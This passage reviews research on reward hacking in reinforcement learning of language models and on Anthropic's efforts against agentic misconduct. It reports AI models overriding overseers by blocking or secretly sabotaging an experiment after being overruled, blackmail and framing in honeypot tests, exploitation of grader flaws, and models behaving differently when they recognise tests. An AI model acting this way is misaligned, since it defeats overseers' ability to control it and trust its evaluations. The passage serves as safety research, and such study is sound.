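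Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers* that a fixed process reward model also becomes less accurate as the policy changes. PRIME (Cui et al., 2025) addresses this by updating the process reward model throughout training. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME derives its step scores from final-answer labels alone and combines them with the final-answer reward. *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024) reports that adding step labels to this kind of reward model brought no further improvement. In the comparison by Cheng and colleagues, a model trained with PRIME averaged 48.9%, up from 39.5% before training. Their own final-answer run reached 48.3% from the same starting model, so this comparison doesn't show that the step scores added much.

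Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, found a larger benefit without using a learned grader. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, whose reference solutions include the intermediate calculations. The reward was the share of the model's steps that matched those calculations, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times the length of the reference. Accuracy reached 63.7%, compared with 53.8% for final-answer rewards. A mixed reward with only 10% of the weight on steps reached just 49.3%, but they report no repeat runs, so that drop could be due to chance.

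Palandye and colleagues' results suggest that step rewards made the reasoning less valid, although they also write that the rewards made it more valid. On a sample of 45 questions, 22% of the step-trained model's solutions were logically sound, compared with 40% for the model trained on final answers. The step-trained model wrote longer solutions, which often contradicted themselves before reaching a correct answer.

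## Graders that accept wrong answers

A program that compares a model's final answer with a known one is harder to exploit than a step score, but it can also be wrong. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of such errors. Programs that check maths answers mostly err by rejecting right answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit, four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the reference. Unit tests, which run a program on a few inputs and compare the output with the expected result, mostly err by passing programs that contain bugs.

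Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of a grader's errors matters more than their rate. A grader that rewards half of all wrong answers at random may do little damage, but a flaw that affects few answers at first can ruin a model that learns to trigger it.

### Random errors

Suppose a grader gives 1 point to answers it accepts and 0 to the rest, and its errors depend only on whether the answer is right. Let a be the share of wrong answers it rewards and b the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The difference is

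J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for a grader that ignores the answer. It is negative if the grader rewards wrong answers more often than right ones.

If the model is right a share s of the time, the average reward in a group is s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a, which simplifies to a + sJ. Subtracting that average, as GRPO does, gives

right answer: (1 − b) − (a + sJ) = (1 − s)J

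wrong answer: a − (a + sJ) = −sJ

With a perfect grader, these would be 1 − s and −s. Random errors therefore multiply the whole learning signal by J.

For example, suppose the model solves 30% of problems, and the grader rewards 20% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, so J is 0.7. The average reward is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.41. A right answer earns 0.9 on average, 0.49 above the group's average, and a wrong one earns 0.2, 0.21 below it. With a perfect grader, these gaps would be 0.70 and 0.30, so training still pushes the model in the right direction, but at 70% of the strength. GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The grader's errors raise that standard deviation from 0.46 to 0.49, which lowers the strength to about 65%.

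Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, built a mathematical model of GRPO around J. In this model, if J is above zero and the policy sometimes gets the problem right, the share of wrong answers eventually falls to zero, and a lower J only slows this down. When J is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers, and when it is below zero, wrong answers take over. They tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 10,000 Python problems and flipping the grades at random, with five runs for each setting. Before this training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems.

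| J | Wrong answers rewarded | Right answers rejected | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Accuracy rose when J was above zero, barely changed when it was zero and collapsed when it was below zero. (In other experiments, even random rewards have raised a maths score.) Rad and colleagues stopped every run after 1,410 updates, when the noisy runs were still behind, and they leave open whether those runs would eventually catch up.

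The two graders with a J of 0.3 also gave different results, so J does not capture every difference that matters. Rewarding wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Rad and colleagues present this as support for their theory, but the theory predicts that late progress is fastest with a grader that never rejects a right answer, and that grader did worse. The runs may have been too short to reach that late stage.

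With a KL penalty, random grading errors lower the final accuracy as well as slowing training. The policy that best balances reward against the penalty multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by e^(J/β), where β is the penalty's weight. If the reference model is right 10% of the time and β is 0.2, the best policy is right 94% of the time with a perfect grader (J = 1), but only 33% of the time with a J of 0.3, however long training lasts. Rad and colleagues derive a similar balance for GRPO but left the penalty out of their experiments.

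Gupta and Joshi list other exceptions. In one study, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped, although J is 0.4 in that case and the theory predicts only slower learning. Another study found that flipping the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best validation reward within 2 points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual answers lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A third study found drops of 0.2 to 30.7 points, but the training didn't use the usual limit on the size of each update, and restoring the limit recovered about 6 points.

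### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

A model can't learn to exploit random errors. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random errors with errors that depend on what the answer contains. They trained models to add and subtract long decimals, using a program that knows the right result, and then planted flaws in the program. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B-Base solved 20.6% of the problems. After training, it had these scores on 500 new ones:

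| Error planted in the grader | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% |
| Rewards half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% |
| Rewards any number within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Rewards any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Rewards any answer containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the rewarded word was "Certainly", the models opened with it and then mostly worked through the sum correctly. When it was "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output.

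Once nearly every answer contains the trigger, every answer in a group earns 1 point and training stalls. By then the grader rewards nearly all wrong answers, so J has fallen to about 0. A flaw that leads to collapse can affect very few answers at the start, so a developer who measured J before training could find it close to 1.

Egashira and colleagues explain the difference between triggers by how often each appears before training and by its conditional advantage, the average true advantage of the answers that contain it. Suppose two answers in a group of four are right. The true rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. A trigger that appears only in a wrong answer has a conditional advantage of −1, while one that appears in one right answer and one wrong answer has a conditional advantage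 of 0.

They then trained another open model, OLMo3-7B, 51 times, each time with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

| Trigger | Answers containing it before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
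| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |

"Reason step by" and "let me verify" were correlated with wrong answers to about the same degree, but only "reason step by", the more common phrase, did harm. If answers are independent, a phrase that appears in 12.8% of them will appear at least once in about 42% of groups of four answers, while one that appears in 5.9% will do so in about 22%. Each time, the answer containing the phrase earns a reward that wrong answers without it don't get, so a common phrase spreads quickly. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt without giving an answer. Right answers also earn rewards, and as they become more common they can displace a rare phrase that is correlated with wrong ones. A phrase that is correlated with right answers spreads along with them even if it starts out rare, and accuracy stops improving once every answer contains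 the phrase.

The "python" flaw became almost harmless when the grader applied it only half the time. The model no longer exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect grader. Gupta and Joshi attribute this to a conditional advantage that was too low, but conditional advantage depends on which answers are right, not on how often the grader makes the error. A better explanation may be that a right answer always earned 1 point, while a wrong answer with the trigger earned 0.5 on average, so a model that can solve most of the sums scores higher by solving them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the untrained model solved only about a fifth of the sums, so the trigger would have earned more at first. When the flaw applied 80% of the time, Qwen began to collapse but recovered after about 100 updates.

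A model can also miss a grader's flaw because it never produces the trigger. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so its results matched those from training with a perfect grader.

A grader that makes fewer errors can train a worse model. Egashira and colleagues took the grader that accepted approximate answers and halved the range it accepted, so that it rewarded near misses on only one side of the right answer. It made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse with it, especially OLMo, probably because they learned to guess consistently too high or too low. Consistently rejecting correct answers of a certain kind did much less damage. When the grader rejected every answer in English, for example, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at the sums.

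Using a perfect grader for one update in ten was mostly enough to restore learning when a flaw had only stalled progress, but the "python" flaw required it for every second update. In most cases the model kept producing the trigger but combined it with correct reasoning. The flawed grader then rewarded every answer equally, so the model learned only from the perfect grader.

The main patterns also appeared in repeat runs with three seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. But Egashira and colleagues used only one arithmetic task and flaws they designed themselves, and a real grader may have several flaws that interact.

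A developer can't detect wrongly accepted answers from the training record alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove this for a grader that accepts every right answer and some wrong ones. (RLVR, or reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, is training on automatic checks.) Training responds only to the grades, so the record of prompts, answers and grades would look the same whether all the accepted answers were right or some were wrong. Suppose the grader accepts 50% of answers early in training and 60% later, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows from 10% to 30%. The reward rises, but the share of right answers falls from 45% to 42%. Moya and colleagues propose a correction that requires someone to check whether some of the accepted answers are right. They tested it on a language model whose reward had been rising while its correctness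 fell, and the correction reversed the trend.

### Unit tests that miss bugs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in a grader. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, has about three tests per problem, and the MBPP+ extension adds about 105 more. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 250 of the problems, using either the original or the extra tests for the reward, with five seeds for each. Zhang then scored all the models on 292 new problems with the larger sets of tests. Zhang preregistered the study, fixing the main comparison before seeing the results. The original tests would count as harmless if the upper confidence bound on the loss in accuracy was below 1.5 percentage points.

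Models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training. On new problems they were 0.20 points behind, with an upper bound of 0.75 on the gap. The weak tests made the training reward misleading but did little measurable harm to the model. However, a loss of 0.75 would be about a third of the benefit of training, since both versions gained 2 to 3 points on new MBPP problems and less than 2 on HumanEval+, the other set of test problems.

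Zhang also examined all 2,821 programs that earned a reward from the original tests but failed the extra ones. About 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for other reasons, such as time limits or mistakes in the extra tests. A developer who treated every such failure as a bug would have counted about twice as many wrong programs as there were.

The errors were systematic, because a set of tests that passes a wrong program will pass it every time, yet the model didn't learn to exploit them. The share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, and the untrained model already made most of the same mistakes. When a group contains a right program and a wrong one that passes, both earn 1 point, so the reward doesn't favour the wrong one. Every passing program failed the extra tests in only about 12% of the groups that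 had a passing program. The two experiments probably ended so differently mainly because the planted word "python" earned a reward on every problem, whereas a bug that passes the tests for one problem seldom helps with another.

Zhang could predict before training which problems would produce more errors. Zhang drew 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share had a rank correlation of 0.80 with the share of faulty rewards during training. The errors were also concentrated, so repairing the tests for 18 problems would remove about half of them.

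Two other small models showed the same pattern of faulty rewards in training. Zhang also trained both for 800 updates instead of 400 and found no growth in the share of groups where only faulty programs passed. For one of the models, however, the test was too weak to rule out a modest rise. None of the three models has more than 1.5 billion parameters, and the problems are short. There may be more to exploit with a larger model or a longer task.

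### Rubrics in medicine and science

Many medical and scientific questions have no single answer that a program can check. Developers can instead use a rubric, which is a list of weighted criteria, and have a language model decide which ones an answer meets. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met. The reward can be wrong if the grader credits criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric leaves out something important. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately.

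The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). A panel of three stronger models from different companies then applied the same rubrics to the same answers. Before training, the weak grader had agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while the strong grader had agreed on 92% of both.

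To see what training was teaching the model, Mahmoud and colleagues looked at criteria that the grader had started to credit within the last 25 updates. With the weak grader, the share that all three panel models rejected rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. A common mistake was to credit a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part.

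The weak grader's scores rose almost to the end of training, so they couldn't be used to decide when to stop. Mahmoud and colleagues found a warning sign that takes fewer resources than the panel. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less probable those answers were when the rubric was hidden. With the weak grader, this gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores peaked.

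A stronger grader did not fix the rubric's problems. In the medical run with the strong grader, the panel models preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. Poor grading can't easily explain this reversal, because the same capable judges made both comparisons.

On scales from 1 to 7, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The rubrics gave 90.2% of their weight to including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% to being accurate or leaving something out. During training, the share of "include" criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer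 and contained more false claims. Mahmoud and colleagues treat the link between the rubrics' imbalance and these changes as a correlation because they did not train a model on rebalanced rubrics.

This imbalance also weakens one of the paper's more encouraging results. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, the model trained with the weak grader peaked and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the strong grader kept improving throughout training. But HealthBench gives 76% of its weight to criteria that reward including something, so it may reward the same padding as the training rubrics.

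All the judges in these comparisons were language models. The panel agreed with human experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that does not show that doctors would share its overall preferences. Mahmoud and colleagues also trained only one model per setting.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much the choice of judge can matter. Two judges, working without a rubric, compared answers from a rubric-trained model and an untrained one. In medicine, one judge preferred the untrained model in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In science, one preferred it in 1% of pairs and the other in 90%. Both preferred the trained model in dialogue and writing, so the preference for untrained models does not hold for rubric training in general.

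A developer needs different checks for the grader and the rubric. Every 20 updates, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades answers to unfamiliar prompts with both the training grader and a stronger one from another model family. A growing gap between their scores points to a bad grader. But both graders use the same rubric, so the comparison can't reveal a missing criterion.

### Penalties written during training

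A rubric can penalise only the faults that its writers thought of. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, developed a method called Dynalize that adds penalties as new faults appear. It starts from an ordinary reward model trained on people's preferences. Every five updates, a large language model, GLM 5.2, reads 32 recent answers with their scores and looks for bad habits in those that scored above their group's average. It can add one penalty at a time, worded so that a grader can check it on a single answer. A smaller model then checks every new answer against the current list:

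new reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

A penalty leaves the list when none of the sampled answers triggers it any more.

Baldo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reply to patients as a counsellor and to write short stories, with 200 updates on each task. They measured quality with two outside benchmarks, scored from 1 to 6 for counselling and from 0 to 100 for stories.

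| Task and reward | Reward model's score late in training | Best benchmark score | Final benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 1.00 | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, Dynalize | 0.92 | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model only | 12.19 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, Dynalize | 10.93 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

A developer who judged Dynalize by the reward model's score would have rejected it, because the penalties lowered that score on both tasks while improving the benchmark results. Without them, about 60% of counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Neither is a serious fault in a single answer, so a reward model that scores one answer at a time can easily miss the repetition.

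GLM 5.2 wrote the penalties and judged the benchmarks, so the measure was not independent. Baldo and colleagues therefore had two other models rate the same counselling conversations. Dynalize's average lead over the last part of training was 0.45 points according to GLM 5.2, and 0.46 and 0.64 according to the other two judges. But one of the benchmark's five scales measures whether replies are natural and free of stock phrases, which is close to what many of the penalties target. Dynalize gained 1.14 points on that scale and an average of 0.29 on the other four.

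Stopping the ordinary run at its best point would have achieved 0.30 of the 0.45-point gain, but the developer would have needed the benchmark, or something like it, to find that point.

Retraining the reward model on the faults did not solve the problem. Baldo and colleagues added about 15,000 pairs of answers illustrating the faults to its roughly 30,000 training examples, but its accuracy on held-out comparisons barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%. When they trained a new policy on the retrained reward model alone, the benchmark score again rose and then fell. The faults that Dynalize found with it were mostly different from the earlier ones.

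A penalty for cheating may work only if it is large enough. In *hacktrace* (2026), a detector-based penalty nearly eliminated cheating on coding problems at weights of 2 and 10, but not at weights of 1 or below, where a program caught cheating could still score at least as well as one that failed honestly.

Dynalize can penalise a fault only after it has appeared in several answers, and checking every answer adds computation to training. The comparison used one run of each method per task, and language models rather than patients or readers judged the results. The counselling conversations and the reward model for that task are private, so outside researchers can repeat only the story-writing experiment.

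## Training Claude on copies of a misconduct test

A developer who finds a fault in a model can also train the model on examples of the right behaviour, but this may correct its behaviour only in situations like those in the examples. Anthropic added such examples after its Claude models did badly on a test of serious misconduct. The models' test score then improved far more than their behaviour in other situations.

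The test consists of fictional dilemmas, which researchers call honeypots, in which the model works on its own, with tools such as email, and can advance its goal by doing something plainly wrong. In one, it reads a company's emails and learns that an executive who is about to wipe it is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In others, it could sabotage a rival AI's research or frame a user for serious crimes. According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and models from several other companies consistently acted unethically in these scenarios, although Anthropic had never seen Claude do anything comparable in real use.

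### Ten thousand examples of good conduct

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic responded. They now think the main cause of the misconduct was a gap in the safety training, though they also considered whether some part of training had accidentally encouraged it. Nearly all the safety training had consisted of chats with a user, without tools, whereas in the honeypots the model acts alone and has tools. Misconduct was also more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. They suspect that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and reverted to behaving as AIs do in fiction.

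The obvious way to fill such a gap is to train on similar situations, so the team had Claude write tens of thousands of dilemmas with the same structure as the honeypots. They then trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant resisted the temptation. The table gives the average rate of misconduct on the blackmail, sabotage and framing tests. Sizes are in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

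| Examples added to Sonnet 4's training | Size | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Near-copies of the test, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Near-copies, with ethical reasons explained | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

Training on ten thousand examples of good conduct in almost the same situation as the test removed only about a third of the misconduct, perhaps because the examples gave few reasons for the right choice. In one transcript, the assistant works in a boat repair yard, where staff want it to sabotage a rival system. It describes at length how dangerous the rival is, then declines in two sentences with little explanation.

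Kutasov and colleagues gave the assistant an extra instruction to get fuller answers, then deleted the instruction before training. In the best version, they told it to oppose deception, admit uncertainty, and argue openly against unjust rules but leave the final decision to people. The new answers included more of the ethical reasons for refusing, and misconduct fell to about 3% after training on them. These reasons appeared in the visible answers because the team had switched off the model's private reasoning.

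### A lower score and a weaker test

Kutasov and colleagues report that training on near-copies of the test didn't reduce misalignment in Anthropic's broader automated audits. In these audits, one language model plays the user and improvises the surroundings from a short instruction, and another grades the conversation. The audits cover many kinds of bad behaviour, including helping with crimes, deceiving users and trying to undermine Anthropic's safety measures.

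They therefore call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without much reducing it. When Sonnet 4 failed 22% of the honeypots, Anthropic learned of a weakness that probably extended beyond blackmail and sabotage. A model trained on near-copies of the honeypots will do well on them whether or not that weakness remains. Searching the training data for test questions would not reveal the problem, because the new dilemmas share the test's structure but not its text.

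Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to train directly on a problem that really is narrow, such as one known trick for getting past a model's safeguards. They object to doing so when the test is a sample from a much larger set of situations.

### Advice about other people's dilemmas

The last row of the table comes from very different data. In these chats, a user asks for advice about an ethical dilemma, and Claude has no decision of its own to make. One user runs security for a power grid. Staff must approve any automatic defence that affects more than 10% of the network, and attackers are exploiting the delay. The user wants to know how far to raise the limit. Claude declines to choose a number, explains why people who know the grid should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals.

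The model trained on 3 million tokens of such chats did about as well on the honeypots as the one trained on 85 million tokens of near-copies, 28 times as much data. (Kutasov and colleagues write in their summary that the advice set cut misconduct to zero, but their later figures imply about 1%.) The model trained on the advice set also had the best overall result in the audits, ahead of the models trained on either set of near-copies.

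A good score on a misconduct test is more informative when the training data doesn't resemble the test. In an invented example, half of all candidate training sets improve a model's conduct in general, and the other half only teach it to behave well in situations like those in the set. If the sets are near-copies of the test, both kinds lead to a good score, so the chance that a good score reflects a general improvement is still 50%. If the sets look nothing like the test, and 80% of the general improvements but only 10% of the narrow ones lead to a good score, then a good score raises the chance of a general improvement to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05), or about 89%.

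Training on examples unlike the test isn't enough to reduce misconduct, however. To write the advice set, Claude drafted users' questions, revised them, answered them, and then rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should think and act. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped revising the questions, misconduct was 2%, which is within the margin of error of the full result. When they skipped rewriting the answers, it was 19%, hardly better than with no added examples.

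This result complicates the comparison with the near-copies, whose answers came from the extra instruction without a final rewrite. The advice set may have done better in the audits because its answers were better, and near-copies with rewritten answers might have caught up. The test was also not fully independent of the training, because Kutasov and colleagues compared many variants of their data on the honeypots. The best variants' scores therefore probably reflect some luck and some fitting to the test. The audits are a better check, but Kutasov and colleagues used an older version of the audits for this comparison.

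Training on other data that looked nothing like the honeypots also reduced misconduct. The team trained models on invented documents that discuss the constitution, such as blog posts and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AIs that behave well. Many of the stories described ordinary difficult conversations, and none were about blackmail. A large mixture of documents and stories lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the team took safety exercises that didn't require tools, added tool descriptions to them, and varied their instructions. Misconduct on the honeypots then fell slightly faster during training.

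The models trained on the documents also stayed ahead of the baseline through further reinforcement learning on safety tasks. But Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that any of these methods would stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward.

### Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on the near-copies of the misconduct test. Sonnet 4.5 then acted deceptively twice on about 52,000 prompts from the test. This is weaker evidence than the number of prompts suggests, because they are variations on a small number of scenarios. A model that has learned how to behave in those scenarios will pass nearly all the variations.

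According to Kutasov and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved in situations very different from its training scenarios, and did so much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or either of the 4.6 models. Anthropic had replaced the near-copies with the newer methods by the time of those later models. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the misconduct test, and Anthropic described it at release as "our best-aligned frontier model yet".

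The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training data, because Opus 4.5 is a different class of model and Anthropic had also improved its other training data, tasks and rewards. Some of Sonnet 4.5's other safety training presumably did generalise, since the model didn't do badly outside the honeypots. Its overall score for misaligned behaviour in the audits was less than half of Sonnet 4's. When Anthropic's staff used early versions for programming, a monitor that covered about 10% of the model's actions found no more concerning behaviour than with earlier models.

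Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's own tests, with Claude models as judges. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of a later assessment, points out that evaluators from one model family may agree because they share assumptions. Anthropic partly addressed this for Sonnet 4.5 by running a smaller set of audits that included OpenAI and Google models among the auditors and judges. Sonnet 4.5 also had the best score in those audits, slightly ahead of GPT-5.

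### Models that recognise tests

A more serious doubt about Sonnet 4.5's results is that the model often identified its situation as a test, or at least a possible one. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by researchers at Google DeepMind, gives the model's sudden drop to 0% misconduct as an example of a score that needed to be checked by examining the model's internals.

Sonnet 4.5 objected to the set-up or called it a test in about 13% of the audit conversations. The rate was far higher on honeypots that closely resembled its training data. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that an early version of the model mentioned being tested in 16.6% of the institute's scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models directly to tell tests from real use, Sonnet 4.5 did no better than its predecessors. So its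 training seems to have made it more inclined to think about tests without making it better at spotting them.

Anthropic then tried to measure how much this mattered. It identified 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed to represent tests, fiction or fakery. One, for example, was the difference between the activations for a prompt that announced a fictional scenario and a prompt that announced a real one. While the model worked on the honeypots, Anthropic pushed its activations in the opposite directions, which made it less likely to treat the honeypots as artificial.

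| Scenarios | Mentioned a test | Misconduct | Highest misconduct with recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots similar to the training data | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage | 100% | 0% | a few per cent |
| Framing for financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the honeypots most like its training data, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved about 11% of the time, so recognition could account for most of Sonnet 4.5's improvement there. On research sabotage, Sonnet 4 had misbehaved over 40% of the time, and recognition explains little of the drop. The table may overstate the effect of recognition, because it shows the most harmful of many directions, and most of the others led to less misconduct or none. It may also understate the effect, because the method probably didn't remove all recognition.

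Changing a model's activations can also damage its reasoning. As a control, Anthropic pushed the activations with the same strength along ten random directions, and none of these changes led to misconduct.

Recognising a test may also change a model's behaviour when the model doesn't mention it. In one honeypot, the model played an assistant that had shared its company's proprietary techniques with students and could delete the incriminating files before a compliance check. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused without mentioning a test. With one of the test-related directions suppressed, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. A developer who discards every transcript that mentions a test would still overestimate how well the model behaves.

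Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.5 came to recognise tests partly through safety training on behaviours similar to those tested. Shortcut learning could explain this. In the near-copies, a contrived situation almost always contains a temptation, so a model can learn to be cautious whenever a situation looks contrived. That habit would not help in an ordinary-looking situation where real harm is possible. The experiments don't establish that the model learned this shortcut, and Anthropic found no evidence that it was trying to fool its testers. Anthropic thinks noticing a test may simply make the model's ethical principles more salient.

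The original test became much less useful once a model could recognise it. Anthropic didn't publish full results for Haiku 4.5, the other model trained on the near-copies. Anthropic explains, in a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, that Haiku 4.5 showed many clear signs of recognising all three scenarios, so the results could not be trusted to represent real situations.

Later models recognise tests as well. When Anthropic suppressed this recognition in Opus 4.6, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to follow harmful instructions from developers, according to a passage Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic adds that suspecting a test may be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case the suspicion would also help in real use. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned tests significantly more often than earlier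 models, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Training on near-copies of a test is therefore unlikely to be the only reason models recognise tests.

### New scenarios

The newer training methods have not eliminated misconduct either. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, wrote new scenarios and searched for ones that made current models misbehave. In one scenario, the model is a research agent at an AI company and has objected to an experiment that would stop another model from reporting on its own internal states. The project's leaders have overruled the objection and scheduled the experiment.

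Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission in 8 of 20 runs, Opus 4.6 in 13 and Opus 4.7 in 2. This is much less serious than blackmail, and the models told the team what they had done. No Claude model secretly sabotaged the experiment, but Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did in 11 runs.

These figures can't be used to rank the models or estimate how often they would intervene in real use. The researchers developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it may target those two models' weaknesses. Eight interventions in 20 runs are also compatible with a true rate of about 22% to 61%. But the Claude models voiced suspicion of a test in at most 2 of their 20 runs, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain their scores. A model can score 0% on the old honeypots and still overrule people in a new situation.

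Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how the models work internally, still considers this a general problem. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also warned that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If so, how often a model mentions a test will become a less reliable measure of how often it recognises one, and developers will depend more on reading activations.

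Training aimed at a test can still generalise. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes AI agents that repeatedly tried to find training methods that would raise small open models' scores on public safety tests. The tests covered ten faults, including deception and sycophancy. The best methods also improved results on a test the agents had not used and in automated audits, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. One possible reason for the difference is that each method had to improve several tests at once, which makes a fix that suits only one of them less likely to succeed.

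## Random rewards that raised a maths benchmark score

Anthropic's added examples showed the behaviour the company wanted, but a benchmark score can rise even when the training signal contains no information about the task. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Alibaba's open maths model, by rewarding its answers at random. Its score on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers.

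The untrained model solved 49.4% of the problems. Shao and colleagues trained it with GRPO on five different rewards, leaving everything else the same:

| Answers that earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 points |
| Answers matching the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Answers matching a particular wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| A random half of all answers | 21.4 points |
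| Any answer with a result in the required box | 13.8 points |

For the third reward, they kept only the training problems on which the model's most common answer was wrong, and rewarded that answer. They suggest this helped because many of the wrong answers were close to the right one, so the reasoning behind them was mostly sound, and because the model still had to produce a result that the grader could read.

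Neither reason applies to random rewards. The model also can't have improved just because most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, because GRPO scores answers relative to their group, and most of the penalised answers would then have been right too. The probability of a reward made little difference to the eventual gain, which was 15 to 20 points at probabilities of 70%, 50%, 30% and 0.1%.

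The effect depended on the model and the test. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved when rewarded for wrong answers, but Llama and OLMo2 models mostly stayed the same or got worse when rewarded for wrong answers or at random. On the 2024 AIME competition, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 competition, which is more recent than the model's training data, the rewards other than the correct one changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

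### Clipping and existing habits

Shao and colleagues trace the effect of random rewards to clipping, the usual limit on the size of each update in GRPO. The algorithm collects a batch of answers and then updates the model several times on that batch. For each token, it compares the current probability with the probability when the model wrote the answer. Clipping stops a good reward from raising a probability that has already risen by more than 20%, and a bad reward from lowering one that has already fallen by more than 20%.

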